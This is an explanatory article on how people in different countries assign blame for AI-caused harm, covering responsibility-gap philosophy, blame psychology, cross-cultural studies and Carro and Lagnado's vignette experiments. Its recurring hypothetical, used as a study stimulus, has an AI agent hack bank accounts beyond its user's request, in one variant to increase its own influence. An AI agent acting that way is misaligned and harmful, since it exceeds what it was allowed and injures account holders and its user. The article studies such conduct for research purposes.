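# How people in different countries blame AI systems, developers and users for harm

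## Who can be blamed when an AI system causes harm

Philosophers ask who deserves blame when an AI system injures someone and no human was controlling it. Psychologists measure whom people blame, usually by asking them to judge short stories. Legal scholars ask who should pay. A few researchers have given the same stories to people in several countries, because a liability rule that matches people's sense of fault in one country may not match it in another.

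When an AI system causes harm, people can blame the system itself, its user, the developer that built it, or the deployer, which is the organisation that puts it to work. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) uses a story to examine whom British and American participants treat as the cause of a loss. In the story, a user asks an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through its own sequence of actions with limited human direction, to make some money. The user suggests nothing illegal, but the agent hacks into bank accounts to get the money, and the account holders lose it. In one version, the developer skipped security tests that might have revealed the danger. If a brokerage had offered the agent to its customers, the brokerage would be the deployer.

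### Cause, blame, punishment and liability

The word "responsible" covers several things when an AI system causes harm. Causal responsibility means having brought about an outcome, with or without fault, so a storm can be causally responsible for damage. Moral responsibility means being an appropriate target of blame or praise. Blame is the judgment people actually make against a party, and psychologists usually measure it by asking people to rate it on a scale. Punishment makes the party suffer for what it did. Liability is a legal duty to compensate, and a company can be liable even if it did nothing wrong.

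A reader of the bank story could consistently think that the agent caused the loss, that blaming software makes no sense, that the user was a little careless and that the developer should pay. Participants do separate these judgments. Carro and Lagnado report that when the user in the story ordered the hacking outright, the same people gave the AI an average of 62 out of 100 for causing the loss and 47 for blame. A survey that asks only "how responsible is the robot?" is therefore hard to interpret. Translation adds to the difficulty because the everyday words for responsibility in two languages may not distinguish these judgments in the same way.

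### The responsibility gap

People usually hold whoever controls a machine responsible for what it does. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) illustrates this with a candle. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is normally responsible for the fire, because everyone knows how a candle behaves. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. For more complicated devices, the operating manual explains how the machine will behave. An operator who knows this has control of the machine and is therefore responsible for what it does.

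Machines that keep learning after delivery disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office tower's lift system that adapts to passenger traffic by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted that wait, because the system had changed its own settings while in use. Nor was the wait a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that society must either do without such machines or face a responsibility gap, in which an AI system causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Matthias considers the first option unrealistic.

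Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the argument to war. He imagines an aircraft directed by an artificial intelligence deliberately bombing a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system acts for reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a targeting error or a garbled order. None of its reasons could justify the bombing. Sparrow then asks who could be put on trial for it.

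The programmers may not be to blame if they warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. Even if they gave no warning, a system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and Sparrow likens blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer seems a more plausible person to blame, because armies already hold officers responsible when a shell lands off target, and Sparrow accepts that this is fair for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if the machine chooses its own targets, the officer's order does not determine what it does, and the officer would be blamed for a decision they did not make. Sparrow argues that people could hold the machine itself morally responsible only if they could punish it. Smashing it might satisfy a wish for revenge, but punishment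 requires the machine to suffer in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent.

Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, reduce this reasoning to two premises and a conclusion, which run roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can justly hold a self-learning, autonomous system morally responsible for what it does.
2. In some situations, nobody can justly hold the programmer, the user or the owner morally responsible for it either.
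3. Such systems can therefore cause harm for which nobody can justly hold anyone morally responsible.

Most of the dispute concerns premise 2. If the developer in the bank story skipped its security tests, it was negligent, and there is no gap. The argument works only if the developer took every reasonable precaution and the user had no reason to expect a theft, which may be rare in practice.

Sparrow adds the premise that fighting in a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths, and concludes that deploying such weapons would be unethical. The argument is about future machines, since Sparrow thought the weapons of 2007 were still comparable to artillery. Sparrow's present-day parallel is child soldiers, who act too independently for the adults giving the orders to control them but understand too little about morality to deserve punishment.

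### The retribution gap

Matthias and Sparrow are concerned with what is fair. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, adds the psychological claim that when people see harm, they want to find a culprit and punish them. If nobody deserves punishment, this desire has no appropriate target, and that mismatch is the retribution gap. Danaher considers it much harder to close than the liability gaps that earlier writers discussed. An insurance fund can pay a victim's hospital bills, but it doesn't give people anyone to punish.

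Danaher warns that the retribution gap may lead people to punish a scapegoat, or to lose trust in the law if it keeps failing to identify a culprit. It may also give opponents of retributive punishment an opportunity, which Danaher, who defends such punishment, considers a drawback. Kneer and Christen point out that scapegoating can be an honest mistake or a deliberate tactic, as when a manufacturer encourages the public to blame the robot. They also note that the evidence for an inborn desire for retribution is more mixed than Danaher allows, since many experiments suggest that people punish for social purposes. This desire is the part of Danaher's argument that could vary between countries. Where it is stronger, the retribution gap would be wider, even if the machines and the laws were the same.

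The phrase "responsibility gap" has meanwhile spread to other problems. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish these:

- A *culpability gap* is the one that Matthias and Sparrow describe. An automated car crashes, for instance, and no individual could have predicted or prevented it.
- A *moral accountability gap* opens when people cannot explain their own actions to those affected, like a doctor who relies on a diagnostic system and cannot give a patient the reasons for the diagnosis.
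- A *public accountability gap* leaves citizens without an explanation for an official decision, because the agency relied on software from a private company.
- An *active responsibility gap* concerns duties before any harm occurs. Engineers or managers who see only the technical benefits of a system may fail to notice, or to act on, their obligation to prevent harm.

On this account, machine learning is only one cause of the problem. Bureaucracies and corporations have long spread decisions over so many people that no one person is culpable. The survey article *Responsibility Gaps* argues against grouping all four gaps under one name, because a remedy for one may not fix another. For example, a law that requires explainable software might give citizens an explanation but still leave nobody to blame for a crash. The culpability gap matters most for research on public opinion, because experiments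 mainly measure blame.

### Replies to the gap arguments

Several philosophers deny that premise 2 is ever true. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a commander who cannot control a particular killing can still control the risk of one, and that this is enough control, according to Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025). The same would apply to a user who leaves a money-making agent unsupervised. *Responsibility Gaps* also reports that Peter Königs calls the gap a "philosophical mirage", arguing that the harms trace back to reckless or malicious developers and users. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* points to the military chain of command, which already spreads responsibility over many ranks.

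Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (2015), propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what military robots do. This would make it certain who is responsible, but a standard objection is that it is unclear how volunteering could make someone deserve blame for harm that was not their fault. If the harm was their fault, there was no responsibility gap to fill.

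In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues, against Matthias, that AI harms involve an abundance of responsible people. He starts with the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver was careful, so he is not to blame. Still, he would be callous to say that the death had nothing to do with him, and the child's parents are entitled to an account from him. Kiener calls this obligation strict moral answerability. It arises whenever a person causes or contributes to a harm and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. It differs from strict liability in law, where proof of due care makes no difference, because a driver who shows due care escapes blame even though he still has to answer for the death.

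Kiener then applies the two conditions to an automated car. Carol wrote software that speeds the car up when its sensors detect a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the sensors mistake a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, the car accelerates, the tyres slip and it crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan must both answer for it because both contributed to it and both had a duty to guard against crashes. The same applies to any testers, interface designers or safety consultants whose work played a part. An engineer whose faulty backup system never came into operation does not have to answer for the crash, because the system did not contribute to it. Kiener's concern is that victims cannot in practice call so many people to account, and that singling out a few would be arbitrary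 and unjust.

Whether this closes the gap depends on whether what was missing was someone to answer for the harm or someone to blame for it. A critic can accept everything about Carol and Dan and still hold that nobody is culpable, since a person can owe an explanation without deserving blame. Kiener asks in response what blame would add once victims receive proper answers, except where the answers reveal a fault. That is a reasonable challenge to Sparrow, but less so to Danaher, who claims that people will keep wanting someone to suffer.

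Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, accepts that people will want to punish someone or something when an AI system causes harm, but denies that this wish justifies punishment. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. Such people feel that someone or something deserves to suffer, regardless of the consequences. Drawing on the philosopher Isaac Wiegman, Kraaijeveld offers an evolutionary explanation for this feeling. Anger spread among our ancestors because punishing others had useful effects, such as deterring them. Anger would therefore have produced the feeling whether or not anyone truly deserved to suffer, so the feeling is not evidence that anyone does. Kraaijeveld concludes that people should learn to control their retributive reactions, much as they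 should control an unwanted implicit bias.

The argument does not apply to punishment meant to deter, or to defenses of retribution that don't rest on intuition. It also doesn't remove the anger, which courts and companies have to deal with whether or not it is justified. Danaher has since argued (2022) that some gaps are welcome, because handing a tragic choice to a machine can spare people a burden they would bear badly.

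Oimann and Tollon trace much of this disagreement to an older one about what makes someone responsible. One view holds that people are responsible if they have certain capacities, such as control and knowledge, whatever anyone thinks of them. The other, which goes back to a 1962 essay by Peter Strawson, starts from the practice of resenting, blaming and forgiving, and holds that to be responsible is to be someone to whom these reactions are fitting. Oimann and Tollon found no author who held this second view and also believed in a responsibility gap. An experiment in Japan and Germany can show whom people blame, but it bears on who really is responsible only if the second view is right. Philosophers who hold that view must then explain what follows if the practices of two countries diverge. They usually reply that a reaction has to be fitting as well as common.

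### How people arrive at blame

In 2014, the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues proposed the path model of blame, an influential account of how people arrive at blame through a series of judgments. People first notice that something bad has happened and ask whether an agent caused it. If the cause was a storm, they stop looking for someone to blame. If an agent caused it, they ask whether the agent acted intentionally. If so, they consider the agent's reasons, and a good reason lowers blame while a selfish one raises it. If the harm was unintentional, they blame the agent only if the agent had both an obligation to prevent it and the capacity to do so.

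The user in the bank story helped to cause the loss but did not intend a theft. Blame for the user therefore depends on whether users have a duty to supervise such an agent, and on whether this user could have foreseen and stopped the hacking. The same questions apply to the developer, who has a stronger duty and probably a greater ability to prevent the harm. Some people will say that the AI agent intended to break in and had a bad reason, and will blame it heavily. Others will refuse to treat it as something that can be blamed at all, a response known as moral disqualification. An average blame rating near the middle of the scale can hide a split between these two groups.

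An alternative account, Mark Alicke's culpable control model, makes blame depend on how much personal control people think the actor had. As Carro and Lagnado summarise it, people consider whether the actor chose the behaviour freely, how strongly and directly the behaviour caused the outcome, and whether the actor wanted or foresaw that outcome. In the bank story, the agent has most of the direct causal control, while the user, who wanted only money, has little control over the outcome in Alicke's sense. Under both models, two people can agree on every fact of a case and still blame different parties, because they differ about duties or about what a machine can intend.

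### How to read a vignette experiment

Nearly all the evidence on these judgments comes from vignette experiments, in which people judge short stories that differ only in the detail being tested. Kneer and Christen, for example, turned Sparrow's war crime scenario into a story with either a human or an AI pilot and gave it to participants in three countries. Researchers assign each person to a version at random, so the groups should be alike on average. Any difference in their ratings beyond what chance would produce must then come from the detail that changed. The method isolates causes well but is a weaker guide to conduct, because rating an imaginary pilot from 1 to 7 has no consequences, and a juror or an angry customer may behave differently.

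Researchers often express the size of a difference as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average. If people rate a human pilot's blame at 6.0 on average and a robot pilot's at 5.0, with a standard deviation of 1.5, then d = (6.0 − 5.0) / 1.5 = 0.67. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The two sets of ratings still overlap a good deal when d is 0.67. If one reader of each story were picked at random, the robot would receive the higher rating about one time in three. When the same person rates both parties, as in the bank study, researchers may instead divide by the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two ratings, which gives a figure that is not directly comparable.

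Comparing countries adds a complication. The table gives invented average blame ratings from two imaginary studies, both run in countries A and B.

| | Human pilot | Robot pilot | Average of both | Human minus robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, country A | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Study 1, country B | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Study 2, country A | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Study 2, country B | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

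Study 1 has a country main effect, meaning that overall ratings differ between countries regardless of who is being judged. People in country A give both humans and robots one point more blame than people in country B do. They may be harsher, or just readier to use the top of the scale, but there is no evidence in the ratings that they see robots differently. In Study 2, the overall averages are equal, but there is a country interaction because people in country A blame robots two points less than humans, while people in country B blame both equally. Only an interaction of this sort can support the claim that one culture is more inclined than another to excuse robots, though popular accounts of national attitudes easily confuse it with a main effect.

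Interactions are also harder to detect. In a study with four groups of 50 people and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error (the typical error due to chance in who took part) is about 0.21 points for the difference between the two countries' averages and about 0.42 for the interaction, which is a difference between two differences. Researchers therefore need four times as many participants to estimate an interaction as precisely as a main effect. A study with 200 people would miss a real interaction of half a point more often than detect it, so failing to find one does not prove that two publics judge robots alike.

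## Why blame might differ between cultures

Psychologists compared how people in different countries blame one another long before they studied how people blame robots. Most of the earlier studies compared the United States with Japan or China. According to each theory, a particular feature of a case, such as the wrongdoer's character, the organisation behind the act, rank or intention, should matter more in some countries than in others. Each theory can be extended to AI agents, though several of the resulting predictions depend on whether people treat the agent as an actor or as equipment.

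### Character or circumstances

In *Culture and cause*, Morris and Peng (1994) tested the idea that people in individualist cultures explain behaviour by a person's character more than people in collectivist cultures do, where belonging to a group matters more and personal independence less. American and Chinese students differed in how they explained social events but not physical ones. English-language newspapers explained crimes more by the criminal's character, while Chinese-language papers explained the same crimes more by the circumstances. Chinese and American survey respondents also differed in how much weight they gave character and circumstances as causes of recent murders, and in whether they thought different circumstances might have prevented them.

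The result about physical events matters most for AI because people may see an AI agent as either an actor or a machine. Someone who sees the agent in the bank story as an actor can explain the theft by the agent's traits or by its circumstances, such as a vague instruction and a developer who skipped the security tests. Under the theory, Americans should give the first explanation more often. Chinese participants should give the second more often, which should shift their blame from the agent to the people around it. But someone who sees the agent as a machine that malfunctioned is judging a physical event, so the theory predicts no difference between the countries.

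The original finding may also be less reliable than its fame suggests. Researchers in Taiwan repeated the test with local university students and balanced the nationalities of the people in the stories, but could not reproduce the finding. They argued that the original sample and stories could explain the difference even if culture played no part.

*A World of Blame to Go Around* (Feinberg, Fang and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that many collectivist cultures have strict retributive justice systems. This seems to conflict with the natural inference, set out in *Not That Important Why You Did It*, that people who explain crimes by circumstances should blame and punish criminals less. One possible explanation is that blame isn't a fixed quantity. A person can hold a rogue trader fully responsible and also blame the bank that failed to supervise him. If collectivists tend to do this,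 they would blame more parties without blaming the wrongdoer any less. In AI cases, the developer and the deployer would then get more blame in China or Japan than in the United States, while the agent and the user would get about the same amount.

### Organisations and their leaders

*Culture and the construal of agency* (Menon, Morris and colleagues, 1999) first compared newspaper coverage of rogue traders. American newspapers mentioned the individual trader more, and Japanese newspapers mentioned the organisation more. The same contrast appeared when American and Hong Kong participants read about a maladjusted team member. Menon and colleagues propose that North Americans think of individuals as free agents, whereas East Asians think of them as constrained and attribute more agency to groups.

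In *Blaming leaders for organizational accidents*, Zemba, Young and Morris (2006) extended this idea from causes to responsibility. They gave 56 Stanford students and 60 students at Gakushuin University in Japan a story about a school cook who forgets to refrigerate some eggs and gives a pupil food poisoning. In one version, the principal took over only after the incident and so could not have prevented it. Participants rated everyone's responsibility from 1 to 4. On average, the Japanese students gave the school 3.84 and the Americans gave it 2.94. They gave the new principal 2.16 and 1.29, a gap of close to one standard deviation. The two groups hardly differed over the cook, at 3.87 and 3.94, as we would expect if holding the school and principal more responsible doesn't make people hold the cook less responsible.

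Some of this difference could come from how people use a rating scale, so Zemba and colleagues also standardised the ratings. The Japanese students still assigned more responsibility to the school and the principal than the Americans did, but the Americans now assigned significantly more to the cook.

Participants seem to have blamed the new principal because they blamed the school. The more responsibility they gave the school, the more they gave the principal, especially if they saw the principal as representing it. Whether they thought the principal had any control over the incident made no significant difference. Zemba and colleagues call this proxy logic, in which people blame whoever represents an organisation at the time because the organisation itself has no body to punish. They cite a Japanese health minister who apologised and took a 20 per cent pay cut in 1996 over HIV-contaminated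 blood products, although the harm occurred long before the minister's appointment.

Another of their experiments resembles Matthias's responsibility gap. Two lakeside factories each release a harmless waste, and the wastes combine into a poison that no scientist at the time could have predicted. The table shows how much responsibility students assigned to the chief executives on a scale from 0 to 10. Each figure is the average of 27 students' ratings.

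| | Two separate companies | Separate then, merged since | Always one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| American students | 5.93 | 4.96 | 7.22 |
| Japanese students | 6.93 | 8.41 | 8.22 |

The merger came after the release of the waste, so it could not have changed what either executive knew or controlled. American students accordingly treated the merged company much like two separate ones, while Japanese students treated it like a single company. This difference between countries comes from a small sample. Asian American students fell between the two groups. Zemba and colleagues infer that the result reflects habits of thought as well as differences in company law, but the comparison with Asian Americans involves only a few dozen people.

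An AI developer that buys a start-up and inherits a flawed agent should therefore expect its executives to face more blame in Japan than in the United States. Yet even the American averages are at or above "somewhat responsible" on the scale, although nobody could have foreseen the harm. People in both countries may therefore still blame executives in cases that fall within Matthias's responsibility gap.

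### Rank and orders

*Everyday Justice* (1992), by the sociologist V. Lee Hamilton and the legal scholar Joseph Sanders, used surveys of residents of Detroit, Yokohama and Kanazawa to study how Americans and Japanese judge ordinary wrongdoing. Zemba and colleagues summarise earlier work by Hamilton and Sanders as finding that people in both countries judge someone by what they did and by what they should have done. Surveys in the same cities found that Americans gave more retributive reasons for imprisoning offenders than Japanese respondents did. If this difference extends to harm caused by machines, Danaher's retribution gap would be wider in the United States.

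In 1993 Hamilton and Sanders surveyed about 600 people in each of Washington, Moscow and Tokyo about wrongdoing at work. They varied who acted and under what pressure, and reported the results in *Crimes of Obedience and Conformity in the Workplace* (1995). In one story, which closely resembles the developer's part in the bank case, an engineer who is short of time fails to test a new car design properly, and a defect later injures several people. In some versions the engineer decides alone, in others he goes along with colleagues or obeys a superior, and in half of them he heads the design team. Respondents rated his responsibility from 0 to 100.

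Respondents generally held people most responsible when those people acted on their own initiative or held authority. They excused authorities less than subordinates for conforming or obeying. Rank and social pressure affected judgments more in Japan and Russia than in the United States. Interviewers phoned respondents in Washington but met those in the other two cities in person, which could have shifted the overall ratings. This difference in method is less likely to explain why the effect of rank varied between cities, because respondents within each city received randomly varied stories.

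Hamilton and Sanders, in *Corporate Crime through Citizens' Eyes* (1996), used the same surveys to examine whether respondents' social position affected their judgments. Education had some influence, more than social class, but the facts of the case mattered most.

A wider comparison supports the same conclusion. Willemsen and Newen (2025), in *With great(er) power comes great(er) responsibility*, asked people in China, Germany, Poland, the United Arab Emirates and the United States to judge two people of different rank who made a decision together. In all five countries, participants blamed the higher-ranking person more and saw that person as more of a cause of the outcome. The size of the effect depended on how each culture understands hierarchy.

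An AI agent is usually at the bottom of a hierarchy. If people extend these judgments to it, they would probably blame a user who orders a theft more than the agent that carries it out in every country, with a larger difference in Japan and Russia than in the United States. When an employee runs the agent on a manager's instructions, people in Japan and Russia would probably also blame the employee less and the manager more than Americans would. These predictions assume that people see the agent as a subordinate that could have refused, rather than as a tool.

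### How much intention counts

Societies may differ in how much it matters to them whether an agent meant harm or could have refused. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (Barrett et al., 2016) reports how people in eight small-scale societies, ranging from hunter-gatherers to herders, and two Western communities judged stories about wrongdoing. People in every group took intentions and excuses into account to some degree, but how much they did so, and for which kinds of wrongdoing, varied greatly.

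Astuti and Bloch (2015) conclude in *The causal cognition of wrong doing* that Malagasy people consider both blame and the threat to society as a whole when they reason about incest. Malagasy people say that incest brings catastrophe even when the couple did not know they were related, that punishment falls on the innocent, and that the whole community must repair the damage. Intention seems irrelevant to these beliefs, and anthropologists have sometimes claimed that certain peoples ignore it altogether. But the same people understand the role of intention when they reason about other wrongs, and even about incest. Researchers who asked only about the consequences of incest would have missed this reasoning about blame.

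The weight people give to intention also varies within a single society. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* points out that people everywhere judge some matters by actions and outcomes alone. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review evidence that the weight varies with the type of judgment, the relationship between the parties and the legal regime, as well as with culture. One of the cultural factors they list is "opacity of mind", the belief that nobody can know what others are thinking.

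Many people hesitate to blame a machine because they doubt that it can intend anything. In cultures where intention matters little to blame, people should blame a robot and a human more equally for the same harm. They should also be less ready to excuse a careful developer for an accident. These predictions are among the least tested, because researchers comparing judgments of AI have mostly worked in rich countries, where intention probably matters a good deal.

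### Beliefs about machines

The theories so far treat the AI agent as a stand-in for a person. Other claims are about machines themselves, and most of these concern Japan. A popular claim is that Japanese people see robots as nearly human because of animism, the belief that objects can have souls, and Buddhist ideas about non-living things.

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that Japanese pictures often show humans and robots as partners, while Western ones show them as strangers or opponents, and that more people in Japan than in the United States believe robots can feel emotions. However, it also cites a review of 50 studies, which found that people in Japan and South Korea encounter robots more often than people in the United States, Australia and France but view them less positively. This may be because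 experience has given them more realistic expectations.

Karpus and colleagues tested behaviour instead of attitudes. They recruited 600 people in Japan in 2021 and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier study. Participants played games for small sums of money against another person or an AI. In one game, the first player could end the game immediately, with 30 points for each player, or trust the second player with the decision. The second player could then give both players 70 points, or exploit the first player's cooperation by taking 100 and leaving them with nothing.

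In the United States, 75 per cent of second players repaid a human's trust but only 34 per cent repaid an AI's. In Japan the figures were 66 and 56 per cent. The gap between humans and AIs was larger in the United States, and this difference between the countries was statistically significant. In a second game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, players chose without knowing each other's choice. Americans cooperated with humans 49 per cent of the time and with AIs 36 per cent, while the Japanese rates were 41 and 42 per cent. Americans again favoured humans more than Japanese players did, but the difference between the countries was not statistically significant.

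Emotions followed the same pattern. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans reported average guilt of 0.7 after exploiting an AI and 1.5 after exploiting a human. Japanese participants averaged 2.5 after exploiting an AI and reported about as much guilt after exploiting a human.

This is better evidence for the common claim than anecdotes about robot pets, but it does not show that Japanese participants treated AIs and humans identically. Over both games, they cooperated somewhat less with AIs than with humans who had cooperated or whom they expected to cooperate (61 against 69 per cent), and the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. It does support the conclusion that Japanese participants exploited AIs less than Americans did. LMU Munich's press release, *Philosophy* (2025), contrasts Japan with "the West", but the experiment compared Japan only with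 the United States. Karpus and colleagues treat animism as only one possible explanation. Japanese participants may have cared more about their reputation, or imagined a human who stood to gain from the AI's winnings.

Animism would also be a poor explanation for East Asia as a whole. Karpus and colleagues cite a report that people in China, like Americans, find it more acceptable to mistreat an automated vehicle in traffic than one with a human driver.

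The larger difficulty is that feeling guilty about cheating an AI is different from blaming it. People who feel guilty treat the AI as something that can be wronged, but they may not think it can do wrong, which blame requires. People have duties to babies, for example, but don't blame them. The experiment shows how people treat an AI that has behaved well, not one that has caused harm. Karpus and colleagues cite a study that comes closer to the question of blame, which found Japanese people more willing than Americans to accept robots as targets of moral judgment.

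These beliefs lead to competing predictions for Japan. If people there see robots as nearly human, they should blame a robot and a human more equally than Americans do. If long experience has made them realistic about robots, they should see a failure as an engineering problem and blame the developer or deployer.

Blame may also depend on what people want from AI. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge et al., 2024) found that Chinese respondents cared less about controlling AI and more about connecting with it than European Americans did. People who want AI to be a partner might hold it responsible when it lets them down, while those who want a tool would probably blame whoever made or misused it.

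### Different norms, the same process

A rival view holds that people in different cultures arrive at blame through largely the same process but apply different norms. On this view, people in every country ask roughly the questions in the path model but answer them differently, above all when deciding who owes which duty to whom.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) shows how much norms about machines can vary. It used an online game to collect almost 40 million decisions, from people in more than 200 countries and territories, about whom an automated car should spare when its brakes fail. Most people preferred to save more lives rather than fewer, and the young rather than the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries that included Japan and China, and people in individualist countries cared more about the number of lives. The players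 were volunteers who had found the website, so they were not a representative sample of their countries. More importantly, the study did not measure blame, and people who disagree about whom the car should spare may still agree about who is at fault once it has killed someone.

Much of the evidence on human cases fits the rival view, that cultures share a common pattern of blame and differ in degree. The American and Japanese students in the food-poisoning study both blamed the cook most, and both blamed a principal more if the harm had occurred while that principal was in charge. Higher rank raised blame in all five countries Willemsen and Newen studied, and intention mattered at least somewhat in every society Barrett and colleagues visited.

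Proxy blame is harder to explain with the shared-process view. The new principal did not cause the harm and could not have prevented it, so under the path model people should not blame the principal at all, yet Japanese students assigned the principal a fair amount of blame. These students may have first blamed the school by the usual steps and then applied a norm that leaders answer for their organisations. That is plausible, but a theory that can reclassify every exception as a norm is difficult to refute, so it needs a stricter test. If the shared-process view is right, differences between countries in how people judge robots and humans should shrink or disappear once researchers account for what participants think each party could do and was obliged to do. Experiments that tell the same robot story in several countries can test at least part of this prediction.

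### Predictions for AI cases

The table shows what each theory predicts for a harm like the one in the bank story. These predictions are extrapolations, because most of the studies behind them did not involve AI and the rest did not measure blame for harm.

| Theory | AI agent | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character or circumstances | More blame in the US than in China, but only if people see it as an actor | More blame in China, as part of the agent's circumstances | More blame in China, for the same reason | Less blame in China if the user acted under pressure |
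| Blame of groups | Similar across countries, like the cook | More blame in East Asia, reaching executives who joined later | More blame in East Asia, including its current leaders | Similar across countries |
| Rank and orders | More excuse in Japan and Russia for obeying | Managers blamed more than junior engineers, most of all in Japan and Russia | More blame in Japan and Russia for giving the orders | More blame than the agent everywhere; more excuse in Japan and Russia if following orders |
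| Low weight on intention | Nearly as much blame as a human would get | Little excuse for unforeseeable harm | Little excuse for unforeseeable harm | Little excuse for meaning well |
| Robots as nearly human | Closer to a human's blame in Japan than in the US | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Experience with robots | Less blame in Japan and South Korea | More blame there | More blame there | More blame there if the user should have known the machine's limits |
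| AI as partner or tool | More blame in China, where people want a partner | More blame in the US for a faulty tool | No clear prediction | More blame in the US for misusing a tool |
| Shared process, different norms | Similar wherever people credit it with similar abilities | Varies with the duties people assign to developers | Varies with the duties people assign to deployers | Varies with the duty to supervise |

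## What shifts blame between the AI, its developer and its user

If two groups imagine the details of a story differently, they may blame different parties for reasons that have nothing to do with culture. Researchers comparing countries therefore need to know which details change blame within a single population. Apart from studies of driving, the main experiments on this question used online participants, mostly from the United States or from both the United States and Britain. Writers often state the results as if they held everywhere.

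### Who chose the crime

Carro and Lagnado ran five studies using versions of the bank story. They recruited native English speakers in the UK and the US through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants gave each party a separate rating from 0 to 100, so they could rate more than one party highly.

In the first study, 50 people read the basic version, in which the user asks the AI only to "generate money quickly". On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. They also saw the AI as more of a cause (80 against 42) and as better able to foresee the outcome (68 against 38). Of their explanations for these ratings, 26 per cent mentioned intent or foreseeability, 20 per cent autonomy and 18 per cent the breaking of a norm.

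The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself. In one version, the user told the AI to get money by breaking into accounts at the bank. A second version repeated the first study's story. In a third, the user only told the AI about his political plans and his wish to fund a campaign, and the AI concluded that money would increase its own influence. The table shows average blame.

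| Who decided | AI | User |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the method | 47 | 87 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the method | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose both | 73 | 49 |

Blame shifted from the user to the AI when the AI, rather than the user, chose the criminal method. Whether the AI also chose the goal made no further difference. However, the version in which the user orders the hacking also calls him "malicious", so his higher blame rating reflects his own guilt as well as the AI's lack of freedom. The AI's ratings are easier to interpret because it carried out the same hacking each time but received 27 points less blame when it was following an order.

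The user's average of 49 in the last row is surprisingly high for someone who only talked about his plans. But participants disagreed widely (the standard deviation was 35), so this doesn't show that a typical participant found him half to blame.

### The same act by a person and by an AI

The AI always does the hacking in these stories, so its ratings could reflect either its role or its being a machine. To separate the two, Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles in stories they gave to another 160 people from the same two countries. In one, a "rogue" AI told the user to hack the bank and he did. In the other, it told him only to make money, and hacking the bank was his own idea. Together with the ratings from the second study, these show how much blame a human and an AI received in each role.

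| Role | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Carries out an order to hack | 87 | 47 |
| Asks only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Decides to hack, then does it | 94 | 74 |

The human received 20 to 40 points more than the AI in every role. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less autonomous, since a person who is told to commit a crime can refuse. This explanation fits the second row well but fits the last row less well, since the AI chose the crime freely in that case. Moral disqualification could also explain the gap, if a minority of participants gave the AI little or no blame whatever it did and so lowered its average. The ratings are consistent with this, since their standard deviation in the last row was 28 for the AI and 11 for the human.

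People sometimes blame the automated system more than the human, as in the driving studies that Carro and Lagnado cite.

### Adding a developer or dividing up the AI

The fourth study, again with about 160 British and American participants, added the developer. In the version where the AI chose the method, the developer had not done enough security testing, and the user went grocery shopping while the AI worked. Participants rated the developer's blame at 82, the AI's at 68 and the user's at 36. In the version where the user ordered the hacking, the developer had found in testing that the AI could help attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants then rated the user's blame at 88, the developer's at 78 and the AI's at 49. The developer's two ratings did not differ significantly, so participants judged testing too little about as harshly as ignoring test results.

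Carro and Lagnado compared these ratings with those from the second study, which had no developer. Where the AI chose the method, the user's blame fell significantly, from 50 to 36, while the AI's did not change significantly, going from 74 to 68. They conclude that adding a human to the story affects judgments of other humans but not of the AI. The user's blame fell even though this story gave participants a new reason to blame him, his shopping trip.

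The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. Only one of the two drops was significant, but a test of the interaction found no reliable difference between them. The stories also differed in another way, because the second study mentioned the user's political campaign and the fourth did not. The first study's story is a closer match to the fourth's because it has no campaign. It also has no developer, and its user received 45 points of blame. Compared with that figure, adding the developer lowered the user's blame by only about 9 points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size.

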